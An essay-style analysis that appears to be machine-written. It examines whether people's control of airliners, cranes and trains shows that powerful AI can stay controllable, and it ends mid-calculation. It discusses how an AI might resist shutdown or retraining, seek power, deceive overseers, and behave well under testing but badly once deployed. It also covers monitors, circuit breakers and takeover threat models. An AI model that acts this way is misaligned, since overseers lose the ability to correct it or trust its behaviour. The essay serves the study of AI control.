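# The cockpit argument that small operators control far more powerful machines

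## What the cockpit argument claims

The cockpit argument is an argument by analogy from powerful machines to artificial intelligence (AI). If people routinely control machines far more powerful than themselves, then an AI system could be far more powerful than people and still remain under their control. An airline pilot, for example, uses small hand movements to steer a machine that can weigh several hundred tonnes and whose engines push with thousands of times the force of a human arm. Crane operators and train drivers also control machines that could crush them, and for the most part the machines go where their operators send them. "Cockpit argument" is a convenient label for a family of similar arguments, not an established name.

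The cockpit argument disputes the inference that people will lose control of AI because it will be more powerful than they are. Russell's description of his research can seem to invite that inference. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), the computer scientist described it as an attempt to find out how people can permanently keep power over entities that will eventually be more powerful than they are. It is harder to say whether the argument also answers Russell, because his case relies on more than AI's greater power.

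### The premises

*Power* is the capacity to change the physical or social world. An airliner has a great deal of power because it can carry hundreds of people across an ocean or destroy a building. *AI as Normal Technology*, an AI policy essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines power in nearly the same way, as the ability to modify one's environment, and distinguishes it from capability. For example, flight simulator software on a desktop computer may calculate an aircraft's motion very accurately without moving anything.

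*Control* is the ability to make a system behave as one wants and to correct it when it doesn't. For example, a pilot has control if they can bring an aircraft back in line with the runway after a gust pushes it away. The *operator* is the person who directs a machine while it runs. In the cockpit, this is the pilot, not the engineer who designed the wing or the airline that owns the aircraft.

The modest version of the argument then runs as follows:

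1. An airliner has far more power than its pilot.
2. The pilot controls the airliner all the same.
3. If greater power alone defeated control, no pilot could control an airliner.
4. Therefore, greater power alone does not defeat control.

This is a good argument, but its conclusion is narrow. It is valid, premise 3 only spells out what "alone" means, and one ordinary flight is enough to make the point. Still, power combined with something else might defeat control, and power might make control harder without making it impossible. Someone who fears AI can accept all four lines and keep that fear, unless it rested on power alone.

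Reassurance about AI takes more than this. The strong version adds two lines:

5. A powerful AI will share whatever features of the airliner allow a much weaker pilot to control it.
6. Therefore, people will keep control of an AI that is more powerful than they are.

Premise 5 is the extra premise, and the argument depends almost entirely on it. Facts about aircraft can help identify the features that matter, but they cannot establish whether an AI will have them. One such feature is that the airliner's force reaches the air through engines and control surfaces that the pilot commands, so whoever holds the controls directs that force. Another is that the aircraft does not respond to a correction, such as a reduction in thrust, with a counter-move.

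Russell doubts that an advanced AI would have this last feature. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he argues that a superintelligent system, one far beyond human intellect, would already have thought of the off switch and taken steps against it. It would do this because being turned off would make it fail at its objective, not because it wished to stay alive. Russell compares planning to simply switch it off to planning to beat AlphaGo, a program that defeated the world champion at the board game Go, by putting stones on the right squares. The rules allow those moves, but it is hard to know which squares are right. His reasoning assumes a system that pursues an objective and predicts what people will do, and an opponent may deny that AI systems are or will be like that. If they are, though, premise 5 is doubtful.

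Generalising from other machines to the strong conclusion does not get around premise 5. People have built many machines more powerful than themselves and have mostly kept control of them, so one might infer that they will probably keep control of AI, which is another machine. That inference assumes that "machine" is the class that matters. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has suggested a different comparison, which appears in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He has no adult allies, and interviews, work trials and references may not help him, since an applicant who means to rob him can do as well in them as an honest one. Like a pilot, the child is nominally in command of something much more capable than he is. One has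 to examine a powerful AI itself to learn whether it is more like the airliner or the applicants, because counting successful flights will not show this.

The kind of AI also matters, because premise 5 may well be true of a narrow system, however good it is at its task, and false of a system that works on its own across many fields. Keep The Future Human, an essay in favour of AI tools and against building AI that surpasses people across the board, sorts systems by whether they are autonomous, general and highly capable. It treats systems with only one of these properties as the least problematic and those with all three as uncontrollable rivals or replacements. It lists AlphaGo among the very controllable systems. This is compatible with Russell's use of the same program, because AlphaGo acts only on the Go board, even though nobody can outplay it there.

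A defender can also treat premise 5 as a goal rather than a prediction. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a progression from rising capability to rising power to loss of control. It accepts that capability will probably keep rising, and proposes preventing capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. The proposed methods include audits, monitoring, automatic circuit breakers and limiting each system's access to what its task requires. This may be sensible policy, but it works by limiting the machine's power, whereas the pilot example was supposed to show that a machine can have enormous power and remain under control.

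The word "keep" in line 6 creates another gap between that line and the pilot's case. A flight lasts some hours, while Russell asked about permanent control. If a pilot fails to control the aircraft, the loss is limited to that aircraft and the people in it. A good record over many flights supports the claim that people can usually control such machines, but that would not be enough if a single failure with AI could be irreversible.

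### Having the switches and having control

*Formal authority* is the right to command or stop a machine and the switches to do so, whether or not the operator knows when to use them. An airliner's captain, for example, has the right to decide how the aircraft flies and a button that disconnects the autopilot. *Effective control* is formal authority together with the information, time and means to make it work. Suppose the captain is flying at night with her thumb on the disconnect button, and believes the aircraft is level while it descends towards a hill. She still has formal authority, but she lacks effective control because she does not have the information that would make her press the button. If she learns of the descent too late, she will also lack the time to act.

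The same gap between formal authority and actual control can arise with AI. According to a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, requiring a person to approve every action of an AI system gives up much of the benefit of automation. In most cases, the essay argues, either the person becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe system without the check wins in the market. The essay proposes other kinds of oversight, such as monitoring that brings in a person when a system departs from its expected behaviour.

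*Automation* is machinery or software that does part of the operator's task without moment-by-moment commands. With an autopilot, the pilot selects a heading and an altitude, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces. This frees the pilot for other work, but she can also go for long stretches without making the small corrections that would otherwise keep her aware of what the aircraft is doing.

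A *goal* is an outcome that a system keeps working towards by changing its actions when circumstances change. A pilot bound for Lisbon has one. She flies around a storm, circles while a runway is closed, and lands elsewhere to refuel if she must. An autopilot that holds an altitude also has a goal under this definition, because it lowers the nose when rising air lifts the aircraft. A thermostat has one too. But the autopilot's responses follow fixed rules, and when they fail it does not look for another way. People who say that an airliner has no goals mean that it has none of the pilot's kind.

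Goals therefore come in degrees, and much existing software falls somewhere between the autopilot and the pilot. Russell's example is a navigation app, which finds its own way to a destination that the user has chosen. He takes this to be the standard pattern in AI, where people supply an objective and the machine finds actions that achieve it. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* points out that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in a range of circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so. This matters for premise 5, because an AI could then have goals and still not resist correction. To resist, it would have to pursue a goal with some consistency and be able to see that the operator stands in the way.

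That ability is part of *planning*, which means choosing actions by predicting their consequences, including how other agents will respond. A pilot plans when she asks air traffic control for a lower altitude early because she expects the controller to be too busy to grant it later. An airliner's computers also make predictions, such as how much fuel will remain on arrival, but they do not choose actions by predicting how the pilot will respond.

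### More powerful in what way?

"More powerful" can mean stronger, faster, better informed or better at planning. The cockpit examples mostly show that people can control machines stronger than they are. This is a problem for the strong version of the argument, because strength threatens control the least of these advantages. Hydraulics and electric signals turn a small hand movement into a large force, so a stronger aircraft gives its pilot more force to direct.

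Speed fits the argument less well, because it reduces the time available for effective control. Aircraft provide some evidence here, since flight computers can adjust the control surfaces faster than any hand could. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses the example of nuclear reactors, where people leave the high-speed work to tightly scoped automated tools and retain control of the overall system. The essay claims that few real-world tasks demand superhuman speed. It also concedes that in chess, where machines are far better than people, a person who teams up with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. The reactor example is encouraging if the fast part of a task is narrow and a person can judge the results at a human pace. If nobody can, people are left deferring to the machine, as in chess.

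An airliner's instruments also measure airspeed and altitude far more accurately than a person could judge them. This helps the pilot as long as the displays are right and she reads them correctly. But if a system acts on information that never reaches its operator, she may be unable to tell a good action from a bad one.

Almost nothing in the cockpit corresponds to superior planning. A system that could predict its operator's next correction, and had a goal the correction would frustrate, might plan around her controls and act before she used them. The strength of an engine is irrelevant to this possibility.

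Yet when people talk about powerful AI, they usually have planning and knowledge in mind. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defines it in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, with every interface available to a person working virtually, from a keyboard to internet access. The definition does not include physical force. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, compares large AI models to high-horsepower motors to argue that governments should regulate applications, not the size of models. He also remarks that motors help with physical work and AI with intellectual work, and this difference is most of the problem with applying the comparison to control.

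The best way to repair the argument is to replace the airliner with software. AI Impacts describes a route to loss of control in which AI systems do not need great strength, only better thinking, more speed or lower cost. People hand over most decisions because the systems make them better, and the systems can often take over further decisions by manipulating the situation. AI Impacts also records the counterargument that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software that far outperforms them, even when it makes many decisions in the course of doing what they want. This argument is similar to the cockpit argument but better, because the software's superiority is at least intellectual. However, it assumes that the software is doing what its owner wants, which is the feature premise 5 was supposed to secure.

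Some critics hold that airliners stay under control because they have no goals or plans of their own, whereas a powerful AI may have both. These critics can accept the modest version and reject premise 5. Others hold that automation can take over without goals, citing mode confusion, in which a pilot is mistaken about what state the autopilot is in or what it will do next. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (Elkus, 2019) makes a more general point in discussing the cybernetics pioneer Norbert Wiener: a thermostat returns to its set point, but more complex feedback systems can easily elude even well-trained operators. This objection challenges premise 2, which had looked like the safest premise. One uneventful flight still supports the modest version, but the strong version needs pilots to keep control reliably. The two objections are in some tension, because if machines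 without goals can slip out of control, the absence of goals cannot be the whole reason that airliners usually stay under control.

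## The case that power does not escape weak controllers

In his written statement for a US Senate forum on AI risk on 6 December 2023, Ng compared AI models with motors. He was objecting to a recent White House executive order that treated the amount of computation that goes into a model as a sign of its risk. A 100-horsepower motor can drive an electric car, and a 2-horsepower motor can run a powerful blender. Ng grants that people can build more dangerous things with the larger motor, but he considers horsepower a poor measure of risk because either motor could run a dangerous medical device, the machinery of a bioweapons laboratory or an armed drone.

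This implies an argument about control, although Ng does not spell it out. A motor on a workbench turns a shaft, and its force reaches the world only through whatever people attach to the shaft. Ng describes an AI model in a company's data centre, before any customer can use it, as "essentially a piece of math", which becomes an application when engineers build software around it. If that is right, people decide how much power a model has when they decide what to connect it to. The argument works well for a model that only returns text to a doctor, but less well for an *AI agent*, a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent with a command line can write and run further software, so it can add to its own connections, which a motor cannot do.

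In his October 2023 talk *AI isn't the problem — it's the solution*, transcribed in the Chinese blog post *TED英文文稿* (2024), Ng said that people have had plenty of practice at controlling things much stronger than a single person, and gave corporations and states as examples. He then turned to aircraft, which he said nobody can fully control because wind and turbulence throw them about and pilots may make mistakes. Early aeroplanes killed a lot of people, but people learned from the crashes, built safer aircraft and devised better rules for operating them. Most passengers now board without fearing for their lives. Ng thinks AI is going the same way.

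This is a better argument than the one about the pilot's small hands. It requires only enough control to keep people safe, and it attributes that control to decades of learning. But learning can make people safe only if they survive the early failures and somebody finds out what caused them. The early crashes that Ng had in mind each destroyed one or two aircraft, and many engineers were still alive to study the wreckage.

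Corporations and states are in one way the most useful of his examples because, unlike motors, they have goals and make plans. People still restrain them, with elections, courts, auditors and strikes. But corporations and states consist of people, so an order to do something monstrous has to pass through employees or soldiers, who may refuse it or leak it. No one weak person controls a state, either, since it is mostly restrained by other people acting together and by other states. Several twentieth-century governments also killed millions of their own subjects, who had no means of correcting them. The aeroplane is therefore a better example for anyone who wants reassurance about AI.

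Ng's Senate statement also includes a hypothetical estimate of the chance that an AI takeover wipes out humanity within a hundred years. One of the world's top systems would have to go rogue (less than 1 in 1,000), the other leading systems would have to fail to identify and stop it (less than 1 in 100), and the rogue system would have to gain the means to kill everyone (less than 1 in 100). The product is 1 in 10 million. Ng offers this to illustrate the method and admits that its assumptions are debatable. Multiplying the figures is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A system able to get hold of nuclear weapons is probably also good at escaping notice, so the second and third figures should not both stay small. If all three figures are ten times too low, the answer becomes 1 in 10,000. The estimate also covers only extinction, and people could lose control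 of AI without dying out.

An informal experiment by Ng supports the same conclusion as the first figure. In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023), a letter from the week after the forum, he describes giving GPT-4, then a leading model, a function that would supposedly start a nuclear war. He asked it to reduce carbon emissions and told it that humans were their biggest cause. He reworded the prompt many times, but the model never called the function and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign about climate change. This is evidence against the fear that a language model will follow instructions with absurd literalness. It is much weaker evidence about later models, or about traps that are harder to recognise than a function that starts a nuclear war.

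### How a small pull commands a large force

A machine's strength causes a pilot little trouble because of how powered controls work. In an airliner with older, mechanical hydraulic controls, the pilot pulls the control column, and cables move a small sliding valve near the tail. The valve lets oil, which engine-driven pumps keep at high pressure, flow into one end of a cylinder. The oil pushes a piston, while oil at the other end drains back to a tank. The piston moves the elevator, the hinged surface that pitches the nose up or down.

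A linkage runs from the moving parts back to the valve. As the elevator nears the position that matches the column, the linkage brings the valve back to centre, which stops the flow of oil and holds the elevator in place. Without the linkage, the elevator would keep moving to the end of its travel. With it, if the pilot holds the column halfway back, the elevator goes roughly halfway up. On newer aircraft, sensors, computers and wires replace the cables, and an electrical signal carrying the elevator's position replaces the linkage.

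The forces are easy to work out for an illustrative case. A common hydraulic pressure in airliners is 207 bar, or 20.7 million newtons per square metre. A piston with a face of 20 square centimetres has an area of 0.002 square metres, so the oil can push it with a force of

F = p × A = 20,700,000 × 0.002 ≈ 41,000 newtons,

if one ignores friction and the slight pressure on the draining side. That is about the weight of a four-tonne truck. A pull of 50 newtons on the column, roughly what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram bag, thus commands a force more than 800 times as large.

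Where the controls are fully powered, almost none of the pilot's strength reaches the elevator. Her 50 newtons mostly work against springs, which designers add to give the column a natural feel. Her pull sets the position the elevator moves to, and the engines, through the hydraulics, supply the force that moves it. A stronger machine therefore need not be harder to command. A piston with ten times the area would push ten times as hard for the same pull. A weak controller can direct a force of any size if that force can act only through a valve she controls.

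That condition can fail. In September 1994 a Boeing 737, USAir Flight 427, rolled over while approaching Pittsburgh and dived into the ground, killing all 132 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 1999 that a valve in the rudder's hydraulic unit had most likely jammed, and that the rudder had then moved opposite to the pilots' command. The pilots could still press their pedals, but the 41,000 newtons of force would have pushed the rudder the wrong way. Regulators later ordered a redesign of the 737's rudder system. Such jams are extremely rare, so the accident does not refute the case, but it shows that the pilots' control of the force depended on a part they could neither see nor repair in flight.

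### Cranes and trains

A crane operator also lifts many tonnes with her fingertips, using levers that control hydraulics or motors. Her main problem is leverage. Engineers measure it by the *load moment*, the load's weight multiplied by its horizontal distance from the point about which the crane turns. Ten tonnes at 5 metres produce a load moment of 50 tonne-metres. If the operator lowers the boom until the same load hangs 15 metres out, the load moment rises to 150 tonne-metres, and a crane that was steady may tip over or break.

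An operator cannot judge this reliably by feel, so the manufacturer supplies a load chart, a table of the heaviest load the crane may lift at each boom length and distance, for a given set of counterweights and supports. Many modern cranes also have a capacity limiter. Its sensors measure the length and angle of the boom and the load on it, and a computer compares the result with the chart. An alarm sounds as the load nears the limit. At the limit, the device blocks movements that would increase the danger, such as lowering the boom, but still allows those that reduce it, such as setting the load down.

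The limiter is an *override*, a command from one party, human or machine, that prevails over another's. It complicates the use of the crane as an example of a weak human commanding a strong machine, because the crane is safer when its operator can be overruled. She shares control with the engineers who drew up the chart and set the limits. People still control the crane, but much of that control consists of decisions the engineers made months earlier, away from the building site.

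Trains show the same thing more clearly. With the first air brakes, the driver sent compressed air down a pipe to press the brakes against the wheels, and a burst hose could leave the train with no brakes. George Westinghouse, an American inventor, reversed the arrangement in the 1870s. In his automatic brake, the locomotive keeps a pipe along the whole train under pressure and fills an air tank on every car. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. When the pressure falls, a valve on each car sends air from the tank to the brakes. If the train breaks in two, the pipe opens, the pressure drops and both halves brake without anyone acting, just as they would if the driver had applied the brakes.

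Even a system very well suited to a weak controller can fail. In July 2013, a runaway train killed 47 people in the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. A driver working alone had parked 72 tank cars of crude oil overnight on a slope about eleven kilometres from the town. He put on seven hand brakes and left the locomotives' air brakes on, with one engine running to supply them with air. He tested the hand brakes while the air brakes were still on, so the test could not show that the hand brakes were too weak to hold the train alone. After he left, the engine caught fire. Firefighters put the fire out and shut the engine down, which also stopped the air supply to the brakes.

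Unlike Westinghouse's brakes, the locomotives' own brakes hold only while they have pressure, and the air leaked out over the next hour or so. The driver had not set the automatic brakes on the tank cars. These did not come on by themselves, because their valves respond to a rapid drop in pressure and may not be triggered by a slow leak. Shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll. It was travelling at about 105 kilometres an hour when it derailed in the middle of the town and caught fire. Canada's Transportation Safety Board later calculated that the driver would have needed to set at least 17 hand brakes. It listed 18 causes and contributing factors, including the railway's weak safety culture and poor oversight by its government regulator.

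The Lac-Mégantic train had no goals, and its engine was off for most of that hour. It ran away because every safeguard depended on something that a tired man, a fire crew or a regulator had overlooked. A defender of the case can fairly reply that the accident is famous because such disasters are rare, and that the remedies were obvious afterwards. Within weeks, Canada required at least two crew members on trains carrying dangerous goods.

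### The same case for software

Examples from machinery support the case only partly, because the worry about AI is mostly about thinking. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, extend the case to software in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that people today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but are vastly more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. In a sense, people today are already "superintelligent" compared with people without technology. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool. They therefore compare AI with people who have AI to help them, rather than with people alone, and see no useful sense in which the AI is more intelligent.

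This argument makes the subject much less alarming, and it seems right for most existing software. A chess program does not make its owner weaker. But the comparison holds only if the AI on the human side is helping. If that AI shares the faults of the system it is supposed to check, adding it may not help.

Narayanan and Kapoor also tie their optimism to forecasts that could turn out false. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They say the control problem becomes far more tractable if AI systems are not much more capable than people with AI assistance, especially if superhuman persuasion proves to be an unfounded worry. It is to their credit that readers can check these forecasts against the results, but the reassurance gets weaker if the forecasts fail.

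The strongest part of the case is a long list of ways to control software, several of which closely resemble controls on physical machines. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, much as Westinghouse's brake does. A circuit breaker halts a system that passes a set threshold, like the limiter on a crane. Regulators introduced circuit breakers for share trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Other methods have no mechanical equivalent. Designers can make a system's actions reversible, prove mathematically that critical code meets its specification, or have a simple and reliable AI oversee a more capable one that they trust less.

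Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to become a growing share of human work, as it did in factories. Their main point is that people who see only two options, trusting the AI completely or approving its every move, overlook nearly all the methods engineers use to control systems.

That complaint is fair, but each method works only under certain conditions. A fail-safe needs a safe state to fall back on, and a system that balances a power grid cannot simply stop as a chatbot can. Making actions reversible helps with deleted files but not with a message that a million people have already read. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that companies will always be tempted to let AI carry out larger tasks from start to finish, which makes the work harder to follow and control. They expect the resulting risks to limit this, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good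 business. This is plausible for errors that customers notice. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the idea that AI is a mere tool, controllable without technical breakthroughs, "deeply wrong", but allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct.

AI Impacts records a narrower counterargument, based on experience, that owning far superior software does not generally disempower people. This is hard to dispute as a description of the past. Calculators, route planners and chess programs outperform their users but have not disempowered them, though users may have lost some skill at arithmetic.

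Kapoor and Narayanan give a harder example in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Programs called fuzzers feed other software odd inputs until something breaks, and symbolic execution engines work out which inputs would send a program down each of its possible paths. Both have found security flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to the systems under test, so the tools mostly strengthened security. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had the advantage for a time, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

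The danger that people coped with here came from other people. A fuzzer only finds and reports a flaw, and a person then decides whether to repair or exploit it. The example is therefore good evidence that society can cope when superior software spreads widely, but poor evidence about software that would make that decision itself.

The counterargument also has a problem of scale, because it considers owners one at a time. In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom AI Impacts quotes in favour of the opposing argument, considered a world in which machines do nearly all productive work, including management and investment. He thought people would find it increasingly difficult to control directly what happens there. Every owner in such a world could be content with her own software even if nobody controlled the overall outcome.

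### The safety record and what it supports

The best figures come from commercial aviation. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted 1.13 accidents of all kinds per million flights in 2024. Seven accidents in about 40.6 million flights were fatal, or one in nearly six million. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a colleague estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed on a flight had fallen from about 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. In 2025, a collision over the Potomac River in Washington and the crash of an Air India jet at Ahmedabad killed 327 people, including those on the ground. Flying is still very safe even with two such accidents in a year, because there are tens of millions of flights.

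Cranes are harder to judge than aircraft because nobody counts lifts as airlines count flights, so there is no rate to compare with the one for aircraft. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 297 deaths involving cranes from 2011 to 2017, an average of 42 a year. In about half of them, an object or equipment struck the worker, which can happen while the crane is doing what its operator wants. Accident figures are also an imperfect measure of control because they miss some losses of control, such as when a pilot loses control for ten seconds and then recovers, and the flight is counted as safe.

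It is still true that people have learned to operate very powerful machines with few disasters, but explaining why is harder. Trains did not become safe simply because drivers got used to them. In June 1889, near Armagh in Ireland, a crew divided an excursion train that could not climb a hill. The rear part had a type of brake that stopped working when disconnected from the engine, and it rolled back into the train behind, killing eighty people. Within months Parliament made automatic brakes compulsory on passenger trains, more than fifteen years after Westinghouse had invented them.

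Narayanan and Kapoor list early aviation with steamboats, mines and meatpacking among the industries where companies competed at the expense of safety. They credit regulation with ending such races by making companies bear the cost of accidents. By their account, then, aviation's safety record depends on inspectors, investigators, liability law and lessons from a century of fatal crashes, as well as on the aircraft. It would be a mistake to credit the aircraft alone and expect AI to be as safe before it has similar safeguards.

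The machines in use today are also a selected group, because people tend to withdraw machines they cannot control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers produce 100 designs, of which 60 are controllable, and that industry scraps 36 of the other 40 after trouble. Of the 64 designs still in use, 60 (94 per cent) are controllable, but the chance that the next new design is controllable may still be only 60 per cent. The same caution applies to Omaar's argument, in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, that breakthroughs often bring claims that humanity has acquired a capability beyond its control. The earlier claims were wrong about machines that people had time to bring under control or discard.

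A defender has a good answer to this, which is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Control works through selection, they would say, and selection will work on AI too. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. Self-driving cars give the argument some support. Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was about to close when they wrote. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think that poor safety records helped to cause these failures. They are probably right, but the sample is too small to be sure.

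But the selection works only if people notice the failure, trace it to the machine and can still withdraw it. A car crash meets all three conditions, but by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account social media does not, because researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act. They also accept that a single company's AI could become so widespread that its failure would be catastrophic, and propose policies against such concentration. The hardest case for them is a system that behaves well during testing and badly once it has enough power. They acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deception, and call it an engineering problem that better detection can handle. They may be right, but cranes, trains and aircraft do not behave better under inspection than in use, so their record cannot show how often inspection succeeds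 with a system that does.

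## The reply that machines have no goals or plans of their own

Critics of the cockpit argument often reply that cranes, trains and aircraft are poor evidence about AI because these machines have no goals or plans of their own. A crane's boom may buckle when the operator is least able to respond, but only by bad luck. Oddly, when Norbert Wiener and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel argued about thinking machines in 1960, Samuel relied on computers having no goals, and he was the one who considered them safe.

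### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless people have put it in, which would mean that a machine always remains subject to its makers. Many people had used this belief to dismiss the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who had predicted that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener agreed that the machines of Butler's day were far less hazardous than later ones, because "they involved only power". The newer machines also did some thinking and communicating, so people could not assume that what had seemed obvious about the old machines was true of the new ones. This is an early objection to premise 5, the assumption that a powerful AI will share the features that make an airliner controllable.

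Wiener's main example was a program for playing draughts (checkers), developed at IBM. The simplest game programs give fixed weights to factors such as captured pieces and freedom of movement, then choose the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to match the games that ended in a win. After 10 to 20 hours, the draughts program could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

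That conclusion is too strong, because the programmer kept control of the program. He lost to it at draughts and could no longer predict its moves, but he could still stop it, reset its weights or rewrite it to lose.

Wiener also compared machines with slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He imagined a clever Greek philosopher who belonged to a duller Roman and often ended up directing his master. But the Greek had wishes of his own before he was enslaved, so the example shows that intelligence helps someone with other goals to get round a master, not that intelligence creates those goals. A very capable assistant might use all its ability to work out what its employer wants.

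Wiener's argument about purposes is better, because it does not depend on the machine rebelling. A machine could be dangerous because it pursued the goal people gave it. He imagined a learning machine that decides when to press the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. Wiener added that a fast machine may finish before people have the information they need to stop it.

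Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. He had written IBM's draughts program, which had learned to beat him. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine is a genie or has a will. He wrote that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer specified. To believe otherwise, he argued, is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

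*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in the business magazine *Fortune*, reported Samuel's reasoning at more length. He said the program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. Samuel expected that programs would one day modify their own rules and even design more powerful machines. But people would first have to show them how, which would require people to understand still more themselves, and so people would stay on top.

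The first of two problems with this reply is that a goal can come from outside and still guide what its owner does. Burck also reports that the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon believed genes program people at birth. People don't choose to be hungry, but they will still resist anyone who takes away their food. A system may therefore resist correction even if its goals came from someone else.

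The other problem is that Samuel's reassurance depended on the programmer knowing what he had put in, and people can now build capable machines without the understanding Samuel thought they would need. He allowed one apparent exception to his rule, a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of people. He thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Engineers still have not copied the brain, but when Samuel wrote they already had the Perceptron, a device that learned to recognise letters by strengthening its connections after successful responses. Today's neural networks also learn by adjusting connections. According to Russell's *Written Testimony* to the US Senate in 2023, training makes quintillions of small adjustments to a network, and the resulting internal workings are largely impossible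 to understand.

Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. In another draft of these comments, Samuel (1981) quoted a view that Wiener had held in 1952, that machines endanger people by embodying human stupidity and not through any independent will. Computers had become far more complex since then, but Samuel thought the conclusion still held. He had some evidence for this, since no computer had shown a will of its own in the two decades since the exchange, and computers had done a great deal of good.

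### From reassurance to objection

Samuel argued that because computers have no will, they are like other machines and people will stay in control of them. Today's critics argue that an advanced AI, unlike a crane, may have something like a will, so we can learn little about AI from cranes. Both think goals matter to control, but they disagree about whether computers can have the kind of goals that matter.

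The critic has an easier case to make than Samuel, because the critic only has to show that some AI systems might act on goals their programmers did not intend, while Samuel had to show that no computer ever would. But the critic's conclusion is also more limited. If cranes are poor evidence about AI, a defender has one less reason to expect people to keep control, but the critic still needs other reasons to expect them to lose it.

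Joseph Carlsmith tried to supply those reasons in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He argues that the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown can be terrible but remains passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and to stop from spreading, but it is not "trying" to spread or to escape the clean-up crew. An AI that sought to keep its power would be working against the people trying to contain it.

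Carlsmith is mainly concerned with systems that have three properties. They have *advanced capabilities*, which means they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They engage in *agentic planning*, which means they make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. They also have *strategic awareness*, which means this model is accurate enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the world around them. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans.

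By these definitions, thermostats and forest fires do not plan, but the Go program AlphaGo does, because it chooses moves by looking ahead on the board. Its model contains only the board, so it has no strategic awareness. Even though it can predict a champion's replies, it cannot predict that an engineer may be about to switch it off. Planning therefore threatens control only when the system's model includes the operator and what the operator may do.

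A bad goal does not always threaten control either. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and is supposed to supply two towns. Because of a flaw in its objectives, it supplies only one during certain storms. People in the other town may freeze, but the AI does not hack into more computers or prevent engineers from removing it. The engineers can take it off the grid and repair it, as they would a faulty crane limiter.

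Carlsmith argues that an AI might go further than that because power helps with almost any objective. If the grid AI could recognise that engineers were about to change its objective, and that it would then stop sending all the electricity to the first town, it would have a reason to prevent the change. Russell reasoned similarly about the off switch in IEEE Spectrum. In his Senate testimony, he adds that more intelligent systems could acquire additional resources and deceive people about their intentions "in the service of a given objective".

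Carlsmith claims only that this will happen in general and by default, and he does not consider disaster inevitable. In April 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent. He calls the figure highly unstable. He also lists muddled ideas about agency and planning among the most likely reasons such arguments might mislead. This worry is fair because the report's main concepts come from people planning trips and felling trees, and they might fit an AI badly.

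### Random faults and deliberate search

Planning matters to safety because it changes how often rare weaknesses cause harm. As an invented example, suppose a machine can meet 1,000,000 different situations and its safeguard fails in 10 of them. One of those 10 might combine a worn valve, a cold morning and a distracted operator.

First consider a fault that arises at random. In each trial, the chance that it coincides with one of the 10 bad situations is

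10 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 100,000.

The safeguard takes 100,000 trials on average to fail. At ten trials a day, that is about 27 years.

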